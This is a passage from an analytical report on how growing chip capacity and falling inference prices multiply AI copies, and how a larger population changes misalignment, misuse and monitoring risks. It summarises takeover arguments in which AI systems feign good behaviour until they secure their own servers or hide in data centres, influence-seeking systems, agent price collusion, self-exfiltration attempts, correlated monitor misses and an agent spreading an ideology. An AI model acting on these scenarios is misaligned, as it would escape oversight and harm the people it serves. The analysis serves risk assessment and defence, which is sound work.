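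The 2.5-fold annual growth is for new chips, while the number of copies depends on all the chips in use. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two figures are compatible because a stock that is small relative to sales can grow faster than sales do. Suppose the world has 5 units of computing and buys 10 in the first year, 25 in the second and 62.5 in the third. The stock grows from 5 to 15, 40 and 102.5, which is 3-fold growth, then 2.7-fold, then 2.6-fold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and few chips are retired, the total will eventually grow at about that rate too.

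AI 2027 forecast that AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Sales in 2026 do not suggest that this was too high. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. That is about a third of AI 2027's forecast for the whole industry's output in an average quarter of that year.

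Chips' rated speed may understate growth in the number of AI copies that could run. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index introduced in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), which accounts for memory and the links between chips. Agents reread long histories, so faster memory helps them more than faster arithmetic does. The estimate covers a single year in which a new generation of chips was spreading, so it would be risky to assume the same growth every year.

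### Demand growing faster than supply

In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated how many output tokens the world's Blackwell chips could write running a model like Kimi K2.6. At the end of 2025 there were 3.4 million of these chips, and they made up roughly 40% of all AI computing capacity. The total depends on how much text each request contains. The last column divides the total by 35 tokens a second.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
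|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Conversation length changes the count 40-fold, more than any input in the earlier table except speed. The same chips that could run hundreds of millions of copies in short chats would run only a small fraction of that number as coding agents deep in long jobs.

These numbers also allow a rough check on Li and Bye's estimate. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, so 14 million copies at the end of 2025 would become about 165 million by the end of 2027. That is almost exactly the top of Li and Bye's range for frontier models, even though Kimi K2.6 is probably smaller than those models and Blackwell chips are only part of the stock. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates come from the same research group and use related methods.

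Epoch AI also estimated demand from software engineers. There are about 30 million, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. Staff at Meta used about a million output tokens each a day. Some engineers at Apple could spend up to $300 a day, which buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every engineer who used AI daily used between 1 million and 25 million output tokens a day, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Chips working on 128,000-token requests might already be unable to meet that demand.

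Demand also grows faster than supply, at about 10-fold a year by Epoch AI's proxies, so the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples every year. In the middle row of the table, supply starts at 1.5 to 30 times the engineers' potential demand, so demand would catch up in five months to three years. In the top row, which has the lowest demand, it would take more than four years. The 10-fold rate is the weakest part of this forecast, because it mixes tokens from small and large models and Google's own figures show slower growth in the latest year. Some users' demand has grown much faster. According to Epoch AI, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at API prices, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026, a rate that chip production could not match for long.

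Epoch AI predicted that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from large models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Developers had some trouble meeting demand, Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours, and rents for older chips rose. But list prices for large models didn't clearly rise in the following months. OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Sol for three months, and Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 below its predecessor. Either capacity was less tight than the forecast suggested, or companies preferred rationing and lower margins to raising prices while rivals were cutting theirs.

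During a chip shortage, users can run more copies of a large model only when someone installs more chips or finds a way to run the model with less computation. Customers who can't get the large model may use a small one instead, so the total number of copies could keep rising quickly while the number of large-model copies grows no faster than the number of chips.

### From a price fall to a number of copies

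It is tempting to read a 13-fold fall in price as a 13-fold rise in the number of copies. The price of a task has three parts:

price per task = computation per task × cost of computation × markup

A given chip can produce more tokens only if each token takes less computation. A smaller markup adds no tokens. If new chips cost less for their speed, the world may buy more of them, but the growth of chip capacity already includes those purchases, so counting them again would be a mistake.

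Suppose the 13-fold fall in price combines a 3-fold drop in computation per task, a 1.4-fold drop in the cost of using chips and a 3.1-fold drop in the markup. A customer with a fixed budget can now pay for 13 times as many tasks, but the existing chips can run only three times as many. If every customer tried to spend the full saving on more work, more than three quarters of the new orders would go unfilled, and providers would have to ration their service or raise the price again. The number of tasks completed is the smaller of the number customers can pay for and the number the chips can run.

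A cut in the markup can still add copies when chips would otherwise be idle, such as at night. However, the low usable speeds in these calculations don't reliably indicate idle chips. A chip running at 12% of its rated speed may be fully occupied fetching data from memory and unable to serve another customer. Over time, higher demand after a price cut can also lead companies to buy more chips, though a provider with thinner margins has less money to buy them.

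On this reasoning, the AI population at a fixed level of capability grows each year by the growth in chip capacity multiplied by the fall in computation per task. With chip capacity growing 2.5-fold a year and computation per task falling threefold, the population grows 7.5-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* attributes the threefold gain to algorithms. That figure is the less certain of the two, with a 90% interval for science questions of about 1.1 to 4.9 after the effect of cheaper hardware is removed.

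| Chip capacity, growth per year | Computation per task, fall per year | Copies, growth per year | Copies after three years, from 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 (no gain) | 2.5 | 16 million |
| 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 21 million |
| 2.25 | 3 | 6.8 | 310 million |
| 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 420 million |
| 3.4 | 3 | 10 | 1.1 billion |
| 2.5 | 4.9 | 12 | 1.8 billion |
| 4.6 | 3 | 14 | 2.6 billion |

The last row probably overstates the growth. The threefold figure already adjusts for hardware getting 1.4 times as cheap each year. If new chips improved at running agents by more than that, they account for some of the threefold gain, and multiplying it by 4.6 counts that part twice.

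All the rows assume that the share of chips running models stays the same. A company that raised this share from 44% to 66% would get 50% more copies, but only as a one-time gain. A company that expects its AI researchers to be limited by how many experiments they can run, like the one in AI 2027, might lower the share instead.

The 7.5-fold rate is also, strictly, growth in work done. Computation per task can fall because each token takes fewer operations, which lets the same chips run more copies at once, or because the model finishes in fewer tokens, which leaves the number of copies unchanged but lets each one complete more tasks in a day. If a threefold gain came entirely from shorter answers, the number of copies would grow 2.5-fold a year, while the number of human-equivalent workers would grow 7.5-fold. Both kinds of reduction have happened since 2024, so the growth in copies running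 at one time probably lies between those rates.

A single company's computing capacity can grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI finds that spending on computing rises about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If each dollar also buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, and each task needs a third as much, OpenAI's capacity for work at GPT-5's level grows about 12- or 13-fold a year. The estimated 7 million workers of October 2025 would become around 90 million a year later, with the same very wide uncertainty as the original estimate. But part of the spending goes to training, and few customers still want work at GPT-5's level when better models are available.

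For the best available models, the same calculation can show a decline in the number of tasks completed. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark at least triples each year. If the computation per task tripled each year while chip capacity grew 2.5-fold, the world's chips could complete about a sixth fewer frontier tasks each year. The total number of running copies would still grow, but the growth would come from models that had been the best available a year or two earlier.

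## Arguments about how a larger population changes misalignment scenarios

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that human-level AI systems would be dangerous if there were very many of them. Other writers on AI takeover, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, often imagine a system far cleverer than any person. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the systems want to disempower people and will coordinate to do it, then considers whether they could win.

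### Numbers in place of superior intelligence

Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computation human-level AI might need. He assumes 10^30 operations to train the model and 10^14 operations a second to run it:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computers that trained the model could run about 300 million copies of it for a year, which is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run on less computation.

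He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure leaves 30 million copies, though he thinks adopting all her central estimates would strengthen his point, since they put human-level AI later and make the training run bigger. Real training runs are also much smaller than 10^30 operations. Extrapolating past growth gives a run of about 4 × 10^27 operations in 2027. If each token takes 10^12 operations and each copy generates 35 tokens a second, the chips from that run could run about 3.6 million copies for a year. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats his estimate that the training clusters expected by about 2027 could run millions of fast instances. At the speeds he gives, a million of them would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people.

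The argument depends on a model needing much less computation to run than to train, but the first system to reach a new level often needs a lot of computation to run. OpenAI's o3 used about a thousand copies per puzzle to set its ARC-AGI record. If the first human-level system needed a thousand copies to do one person's work, 3.6 million copies would do the work of 3,600 people. Karnofsky's population would then appear a year or more later, when the same work took far less computation, and by then other developers would probably have similar systems.

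*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that to earn money from a physical product, a company has to refine designs, find parts, run trials, get regulators' approval and win customers, while its competitors lobby against it. A million copies can work on a million designs at once, but they can't make a clinical trial finish sooner. Such delays matter less for software and financial trading, and trading is one of Karnofsky's main examples of how the copies could earn money.

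### Harm with no single system responsible

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slower kind of catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, and worse at the goals behind them, such as less crime. Police forces, companies and legislatures that rely on it would get better figures while drifting from what people wanted, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

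Christiano's second mechanism is more sudden. Training may produce systems that seek influence, which would do well in tests because good behaviour helps them gain it. Once society depends on these systems, a war or a cyberattack could set off a cascade in which many of them stop cooperating at about the same time. Christiano assumes that AI is in wide use, but he doesn't mention the price or number of copies. A few thousand institutions running expensive systems would be enough for such a cascade.

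*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes companies that hand their management to software because rivals that do so are pulling ahead. The automated companies trade with one another faster than regulators can follow, and eventually they use up resources that people need to survive. The outcome is the same in versions where engineers lose their jobs before managers and where banks keep up. Critch compares the process to a group's walk to a restaurant, which continues if one person stops. Fixing or shutting down one AI system wouldn't change the outcome, because the cause is competitive pressure. His argument doesn't assume cheap copies, but they would add to that pressure, since a company that kept its human staff would fall further behind on cost.

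Critch's story may depend on misaligned systems more than it first appears to. If each company's AI did what its owners wanted, the owners could tell it to leave the drinking water alone. In the story, though, nobody can read the companies' real objectives, which are networks of parameters, and the boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power even if no AI seeks it. According to the paper, economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work. About 60% of US economic output goes to labour, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. The paper gives four reasons why firms would replace people. One is cheap copying, because a human expert takes years to train, while a firm can copy an AI system for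 the cost of the computing. The others are competition, lighter regulation of AI than of human labour, and a growing reluctance to train people for jobs that may disappear. These reasons apply whenever AI costs less than a wage, so a further 13-fold fall in price adds less to them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption. The assumption matters because cheaper copies can't make up for a halt in progress. If the best models stopped improving, falling prices would spread AI through the jobs it could already do, and people would keep the others.

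Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the number of copies a larger role in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They note that developers can spread the cost of training a model over millions of instances, and they expect networks of agents to become larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that ought to compete may collude. Aligning each agent with its owner doesn't prevent fighting, since two armies with perfectly obedient AI can still go to war.

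Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give price the most central role. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they argue that general intelligence might first appear in a network of limited agents that pass work to one another. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and the agent in charge writes the report. They expect such networks because frontier models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised ones.

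A steep fall in the price of frontier models could weaken the incentive to use networks of cheaper specialised models. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialised models might still be slightly cheaper, though this would be a much smaller incentive. They expect the network to stay sparse if connecting agents to a business is expensive, and to grow faster than safety measures can if that cost falls to almost nothing. They also see an advantage in networks, because overseers can record and regulate transactions between agents more easily than they can inspect the reasoning inside one very capable system.

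### One failure in a million

The simplest effect of a larger population requires no theory of takeover. If a failure happens once in a million tasks, a billion tasks will produce about 1,000 failures:

expected failures = n × p = 10^9 × 10^−6 = 1,000

If the chance of failure in each task is p, the chance of at least one failure in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, this is 63% after a million tasks and practically 100% after a billion. A developer who runs 1,000 tests before release has only a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

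*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small test to predict risks across many more prompts. The method measures the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to each prompt, even when that probability is tiny, instead of only recording whether it gave one. It then uses the ten riskiest prompts to fit a line showing how the highest risk grows with the number of prompts, and extends that line. When the method used 900 prompts to predict risks among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

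The forecasts work for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test contained. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion tasks is a million-fold increase, which is outside that range. The method also assumes that real users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and an attacker will look for prompts that don't.

As the AI population grows, developers have to keep lowering the failure rate to hold the number of failures constant. If the work done by AI at a given capability level grows 7.5-fold a year, as the estimates for chips and algorithms imply, the failure rate has to fall 7.5-fold a year too. A thousand attempts by agents to copy themselves to outside servers would be much more serious than a thousand wrong refunds, because one successful attempt might be enough to cause serious harm.

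### Copies that fail together

The expected number of failures doesn't show whether they happen separately or all at once. If the billion tasks fail independently, the total will nearly always be between 900 and 1,100, or about three a day over a year. Engineers could study these failures and fix the causes. Suppose instead there is a one-in-a-million chance of an event that makes every copy fail at every task. The expected number of failures is still 1,000, but the actual number will almost certainly be zero, and if the event happens it will be a billion.

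Real populations lie somewhere between these extremes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much independent judgement a group of copies contains, using this formula:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Ten copies of Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the copies always make the same ones. The ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Accuracy stayed between 66 and 70% when the number of copies increased to 40, no better than one copy working alone.

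As the number of copies grows, the effective number of independent forecasters approaches a limit of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between copies. A million copies with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even a correlation of 0.01, which might be hard to detect in a small test, reduces a million copies to the equivalent of about 100.

Some of the correlation comes from the training that teaches a model which answers people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Using models from different families lowered it to about 0.40, so ten such agents would be equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

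Buying models from several companies provides limited help. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions. By the formula above, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the models may have seen the answers to a few questions in training, which could distort the figures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

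*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked 15 small models to estimate quantities, helps explain why adding copies does so little. Answers from copies of the same model varied randomly and independently around that model's average, so averaging many copies removes this variation. Adding copies does not remove errors that the models share, and different models' average answers were wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme questions counted for less.

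All the agents in these experiments faced the same questions. Copies in ordinary use work on different tasks, so a million of them won't routinely fail together. They are more likely to fail together when they all encounter the same thing, such as a web page with hidden instructions, a faulty update or an opportunity to escape control. The effective number of independent systems can therefore be large for everyday mistakes and close to one for an aim that training has given every copy.

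The single-system and population-level scenarios can overlap. If thousands of companies run the same misaligned model, its copies might act as one party even though no one company controls them all. Hammond and colleagues think the high cost of training will leave many agents running on a few similar models. The Microsoft cloud data described earlier fit this view, because even firms that used several models mostly relied on one.

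Similarity between copies also has advantages. A flaw found in one copy is present in all of them, so a developer can correct every copy on its own servers at once. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies of one model are also less likely to work against each other, which is useful if the model is sound. To reduce the risks of similarity, Hammond and colleagues suggest using a wider range of models, releasing updates gradually and watching for agents that start to behave alike. Gradual release costs the least of the three and limits how many copies a bad update can reach before someone notices.

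### When a dangerous task becomes cheap

Falling prices affect misuse most directly by changing when people can afford it. Suppose a frontier model becomes able to do a dangerous task, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a common program, for $1,000. The table shows what the task would cost later under three rates of price decline from the price studies.

| Fall in price | After one year | After two years | After three years |
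|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | $77 | $5.90 | $0.46 |
| 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years | $27 | $2.80 | $0.60 |
| 2.1-fold a year | about $480 | about $230 | about $110 |

The first rate is the average Roodman and Emberson measured for Epoch AI. The second is based on the finding that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. The third is close to the OECD's index of all models on sale.

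An attacker buys the cheapest model that works rather than the average one, so the first two rows are the better guide if the cheap model can do the task. That is uncertain, because small models often match larger ones on benchmarks but do worse on unfamiliar work. The price of a dangerous task probably falls more slowly than the benchmark records suggest, though perhaps not as slowly as in the third row.

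A price of $1,000 per attempt in the first year wouldn't stop a criminal gang. The fall to $77 a year later matters more for people who would try something on a whim, and for the number of attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each success costs about $10,000 at first and $770 after the fall. At the lower price, an attacker could try a long list of targets instead of choosing one.

Price is a much stronger barrier for expensive tasks. If a dangerous project costs $10 million in tokens, only governments and large organisations can pay for it. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the project costs $770,000 after one year and about $4,600 after three, when almost any group could afford it. If they fall 2.1-fold a year, it still costs over $1 million after three years. The slower decline gives defenders more time to find and repair the flaws and decide what to restrict.

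The developer of a closed model can also refuse to do the task or close the account. That protection weakens when an open-weight model matches the closed frontier, which takes about four months on average. By then, at the 13-fold rate, a task that first cost $1,000 would cost about $430. For a task of this size, the developer's control therefore matters more than the price, and that control may end before the price has fallen very far.

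### Paying for defence with cheap tokens

Defenders buy tokens at the same prices, and a company can pay for a second model to read everything its agents do. The 30-step coding job described earlier produces a record of about 40,000 tokens. A small model priced at $0.10 per million input tokens can read it for $0.004, less than 1% of the job's input cost with caching at GPT-5.6 Sol's launch price. With a monitor priced the same as Sol, at $5 per million, reading the record costs $0.20, about a third of that input cost.

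A general fall in inference prices doesn't reduce monitoring's share of the total cost, because the agent gets cheaper too. Monitoring is cheap relative to the agent only when a small model can do it well enough. Small models have the most trouble evaluating the most capable agents, so cheap monitoring suits the many ordinary copies better than the few at the frontier.

False alarms add a staffing cost that doesn't fall with token prices. Suppose a monitor checks a billion tasks, 1,000 of which involve serious misbehaviour. It catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on one harmless task in a thousand. Staff then have about a million alerts to check, which at five minutes each would keep about 45 people busy for a year. A large company can afford that, but only about one alert in 1,100 would be real, and people become careless when nearly every alarm is false.

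Shared errors are a harder problem for this defence. If each of two monitors misses 10% of bad cases and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. In general, the share that both miss is:

both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share that each monitor misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If monitors' misses were as correlated as the quiz errors of different model families (0.40), both monitors would miss 4.6%. At the 0.70 that Begin and colleagues found for copies of one model, both would miss 7.3%, so the second monitor would add very little. Nobody has shown that monitors' misses are as correlated as models' quiz errors. Still, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families may overstate how many independent checks a system has.

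Christiano worries about a deeper problem than shared mistakes. If AI systems become too sophisticated for people to check, people will need other AI systems to look for influence-seeking, and the same kind of training could make those systems seek influence too. Karnofsky similarly argues that a "balance of power" between AI systems in many hands would stop one rogue company or state from dominating, but wouldn't help if the systems were willing to side with one another against people.

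Defensive copies should therefore work best against human attackers and against one developer's faulty model. They are least useful against a fault that nearly all models share. Defence also depends on deployers choosing to pay for it. Tomašev and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, because thorough safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive. Stolen or carelessly run copies most need monitoring and are the least likely to have it.

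### Chips in few hands

A small number of companies own most AI chips, and a copy can't run without chips. This is a good reason to doubt that unmonitored copies will soon outnumber monitored ones. It is less reassuring about the single-system scenario, because a company that runs tens of millions of copies of one model already has the population that Karnofsky describes. Concentrated ownership doesn't keep the number of deployers small either, since the owners sell access to anyone who can pay.

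AI copies would be easier to switch off if most of them ran in a few places. Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down or attack the few places where most servers are, but he thinks AI systems would prepare for this by behaving well until they had secured computers of their own. For example, they might recruit people to rent servers for them, or hide their activity inside a company's data centre. He calls these examples speculative, but thinks a very large population of copies could hide in a small space.

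Electricity use makes that last claim doubtful at present efficiency. AI 2027's forecast implies that a megawatt can run about 1,100 very fast copies, or roughly 13,500 copies at 35 tokens a second each. At the slower speed, a hidden site drawing 10 megawatts could run about 135,000 copies, as many as a large company has employees. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would need about 22 gigawatts, which is the output of some 20 large nuclear reactors and would be impossible to hide.

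This limit would weaken if each token took less computation to produce. If computation per token fell threefold a year, the same 10 megawatts could run about 3.6 million copies after three years, though these would be copies of a three-year-old model and the defenders would have newer ones. The electricity limit would not apply to copies hidden inside ordinary data centres, so auditing what rented servers are doing would be a better safeguard than searching for secret buildings.

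### Weaker copies and scarce attention

The cheapest copies are also much less capable than the best ones. Karnofsky's argument depends on systems that can do what skilled people do, and in autumn 2026 the cheap models scored less than a tenth as high as the best models on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. The forecasting experiments suggest that running more copies doesn't make up for this when they share the same blind spots. For now, falling prices add little to the risk of a takeover by weak copies.

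Tomašev and colleagues would answer that agents with different skills can do more together than any one of them can. That may be right for jobs that divide easily into parts, like the financial report, but it is less convincing for jobs that need an ability every agent lacks. The population-level arguments hold up better against this objection because they don't need highly capable copies. A mediocre system can still approve loans or manage staff, and its rare failures will still add up across many copies. Cheap copies also improve over time, as models about as capable as last year's best become available at budget prices.

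The time people have to check AI work limits how many copies they can use. Suppose a copy costs $12 a day to run, and an engineer who earns $120 an hour spends ten minutes a day checking its work. The checking costs $20, for a total of $32 a day. If token prices fall 13-fold, running the copy costs $0.92 and the total falls to $20.92, so the same budget pays for only 1.5 times as many copies. If the company also stops checking, the budget pays for about 35 times as many. At ten minutes per copy, an engineer can check at most 48 copies in an eight-hour day, so 100 million copies would need about two million full-time reviewers.

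As long as people review all the work, falling token prices hardly increase the number of AI copies. However, dropping the review saves about 96% of the total cost after the price fall, up from less than two thirds before it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose to firms that don't. A middle course is for people to review only what an automated monitor flags, but the company's safety then depends on what the monitor misses.

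Humans will keep checking some work because customers or the law demand it, as with medicines and aircraft. For other work, Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful firms charge more. Buyers would pay extra only if the certificates were reliable, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of complex tasks in advance.

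## Experiments and incidents with many AI agents

If a large population of agents is dangerous in a way that one agent isn't, adding agents to an experiment should change the result. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that most studies can't show this because they compare a single agent with a group of one fixed size. A few experiments vary the group size. Two events in 2026, a social network for AI agents and a break-in during an OpenAI evaluation, also involved large numbers of live agents.

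### Conventions in groups of copies

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 copies of a model played a naming game. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random and asked each to choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a group. With each of the four models tested, the group still settled on a single letter, and with three of them this took about 15 rounds or fewer. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

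The groups also developed preferences that the individual agents didn't seem to have. When the list contained only Q and M, a Llama model with no history picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, statistically no different from chance. By an agent's third game, its earlier results had raised the rate to about 56%, and the groups came to favour M. Asking one agent a single question would not have revealed this. But the preference still comes from the single model, since Ashery and colleagues found it by recording what one agent chose after each possible history.

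Flint and colleagues used such records to study much larger groups. They measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate whole populations without running the model each time. The simulations closely matched direct runs. For GPT-4o and one pair of words, the share of runs that ended on the favoured word rose from 63% to 100% as the group grew. Every run ended the same way with two agents for one model and pair of words, but this took about 10,000 agents for another.

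In a small group, a few early matches can lead everyone to adopt either word. In a large group, these chance effects average out, and a slight bias shared by the copies decides the outcome every time. A developer who tests groups of 24 may see a bad convention in only some runs, while a deployment of 10,000 copies would reliably either produce it or avoid it. Once the group is larger than the threshold size, adding more copies doesn't change the outcome in this game.

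Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few agents could overturn a settled convention. They added "committed" agents that always played the other letter. The share needed to flip the group ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In a similar earlier experiment with people, the share was about 25%.

*Indirect tipping*, a later study by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), found that the share of agents needed to move a group to another word changes as the population grows, then levels off. Among copies of one DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could move the group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. Attackers could sometimes reduce the total share needed by steering the group through a third word, but fewer than 10% of such routes did so.

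If the share needed stays constant at 3%, it takes 30 agents to sway a population of 1,000 and 30,000 to sway a million. A bigger population is therefore harder for a fixed number of attackers to sway, but falling prices also make attackers cheaper. At the earlier estimate of $12 a day per copy, 30,000 copies cost $360,000 a day, and after a 13-fold fall in price they cost about $28,000. It is unclear whether 3% could overturn a norm that matters, such as respecting a restriction, because agents in the naming game have no reason to prefer one word over another.

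Agreement can also get harder as a group grows. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-analyses experiments by De Marzo, Castellano and García, who showed each agent its peers' opinions and fitted a formula to its response:

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1]

Here P is the probability that the agent adopts opinion A, m is A's lead over opinion B as a share of the group, and β is how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of agents hold A, so m is 0.2. If β is 1.5, the next agent adopts A with 65% probability, and the lead grows. If β is 0.5, the probability is 55%, and the lead shrinks. A group can reach consensus only when β is above 1, and for some models β falls below 1 once the group is large enough.

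The re-analysis attributes this limit to how well a model can identify which opinion is ahead. If that is right, better models could agree in larger groups, and a platform that displays a vote count might remove the limit.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how likely an agent is to adopt a claim when different numbers of peers endorse it. A few endorsements had little effect, but past a threshold most agents adopted the claim. The threshold depended on how plausible the claim was, how reliable its source seemed and the agent's own disposition. Removing a consensus was far harder than establishing one. If a developer corrects only a few agents in such a group, they may therefore return to the consensus, which is a reason to update all the copies at once.

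### Sellers that keep prices high

Competing sellers can harm buyers without any of them breaking a rule, if each avoids undercutting the others. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that sellers run by language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. Small changes in the wording of the sellers' instructions substantially affected how high prices went.

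In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers. The sellers all ran on DeepSeek-R1 models and were instructed to maximise long-run profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

Three sellers kept prices higher than two did, but the high prices collapsed with five, even though every seller was a copy of the same model. Economists also expect collusion among human sellers to become harder to sustain as their number grows, because each additional competitor makes undercutting more tempting.

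Differences between sellers mostly weakened collusion as well. When only one of two sellers took long-run profit into account, prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%. When one had less market data, prices were 7% above the competitive level. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, with prices 21% above the competitive level, because the large model led on price and the small one followed.

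Deployers' choices can matter as much as the number of sellers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Sellers that saw the full history of their own and their rival's prices, and set a new price every round, could keep prices high. Sellers that worked from a summary and updated their pricing plan only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. Variety among deployers doesn't reliably protect buyers, because in some mixed markets one seller set a high price and the other learned to stay just below it, so both earned more than competition would normally allow.

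### Larger teams on the same task

Adding agents to a task can improve or worsen the results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving each of 260 configurations the same amount of computation. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task, where each step depends on the last, a team of agents working separately scored 70% lower than a single agent.

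Teams of agents tended to lose their advantage on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Teams also increased errors, by 17.2 times when agents worked independently and by 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work before combining it. Kim and colleagues' model predicted the best arrangement for 87% of new cases but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

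The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they give each agent in a team fewer tokens than an agent working alone. A firm that can buy 13 times as many tokens can give each agent more, so cheaper inference might reduce some of the losses. It wouldn't remove the losses that arise because agents have to fit what they know into short messages.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which the researchers treat as the most efficient size. But every team had the same task, and total token use rose with team size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. The scaling test didn't measure whether the extra tokens produced better software. The number of possible pairs of agents, a rough measure of how much communication a team might need, rises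 from 28 with eight agents to 496 with 32.

Better tools can reduce these coordination problems. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that catches conflicting changes to shared code as agents make them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores rose steadily as the maximum number of agents increased from two to eight. The cost rose in proportion to the number of agents, while the time taken stayed about the same. Lower prices would allow larger teams for work like this.

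### Ideas that pass from agent to agent

One compromised agent could turn into many if it spreads an idea that leads other agents to pass it on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind Viruses* with teams of six agents working on a shared coding project. One agent had instructions to hold and spread an ideology and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its notes at the end of the run clearly advocated the ideology.

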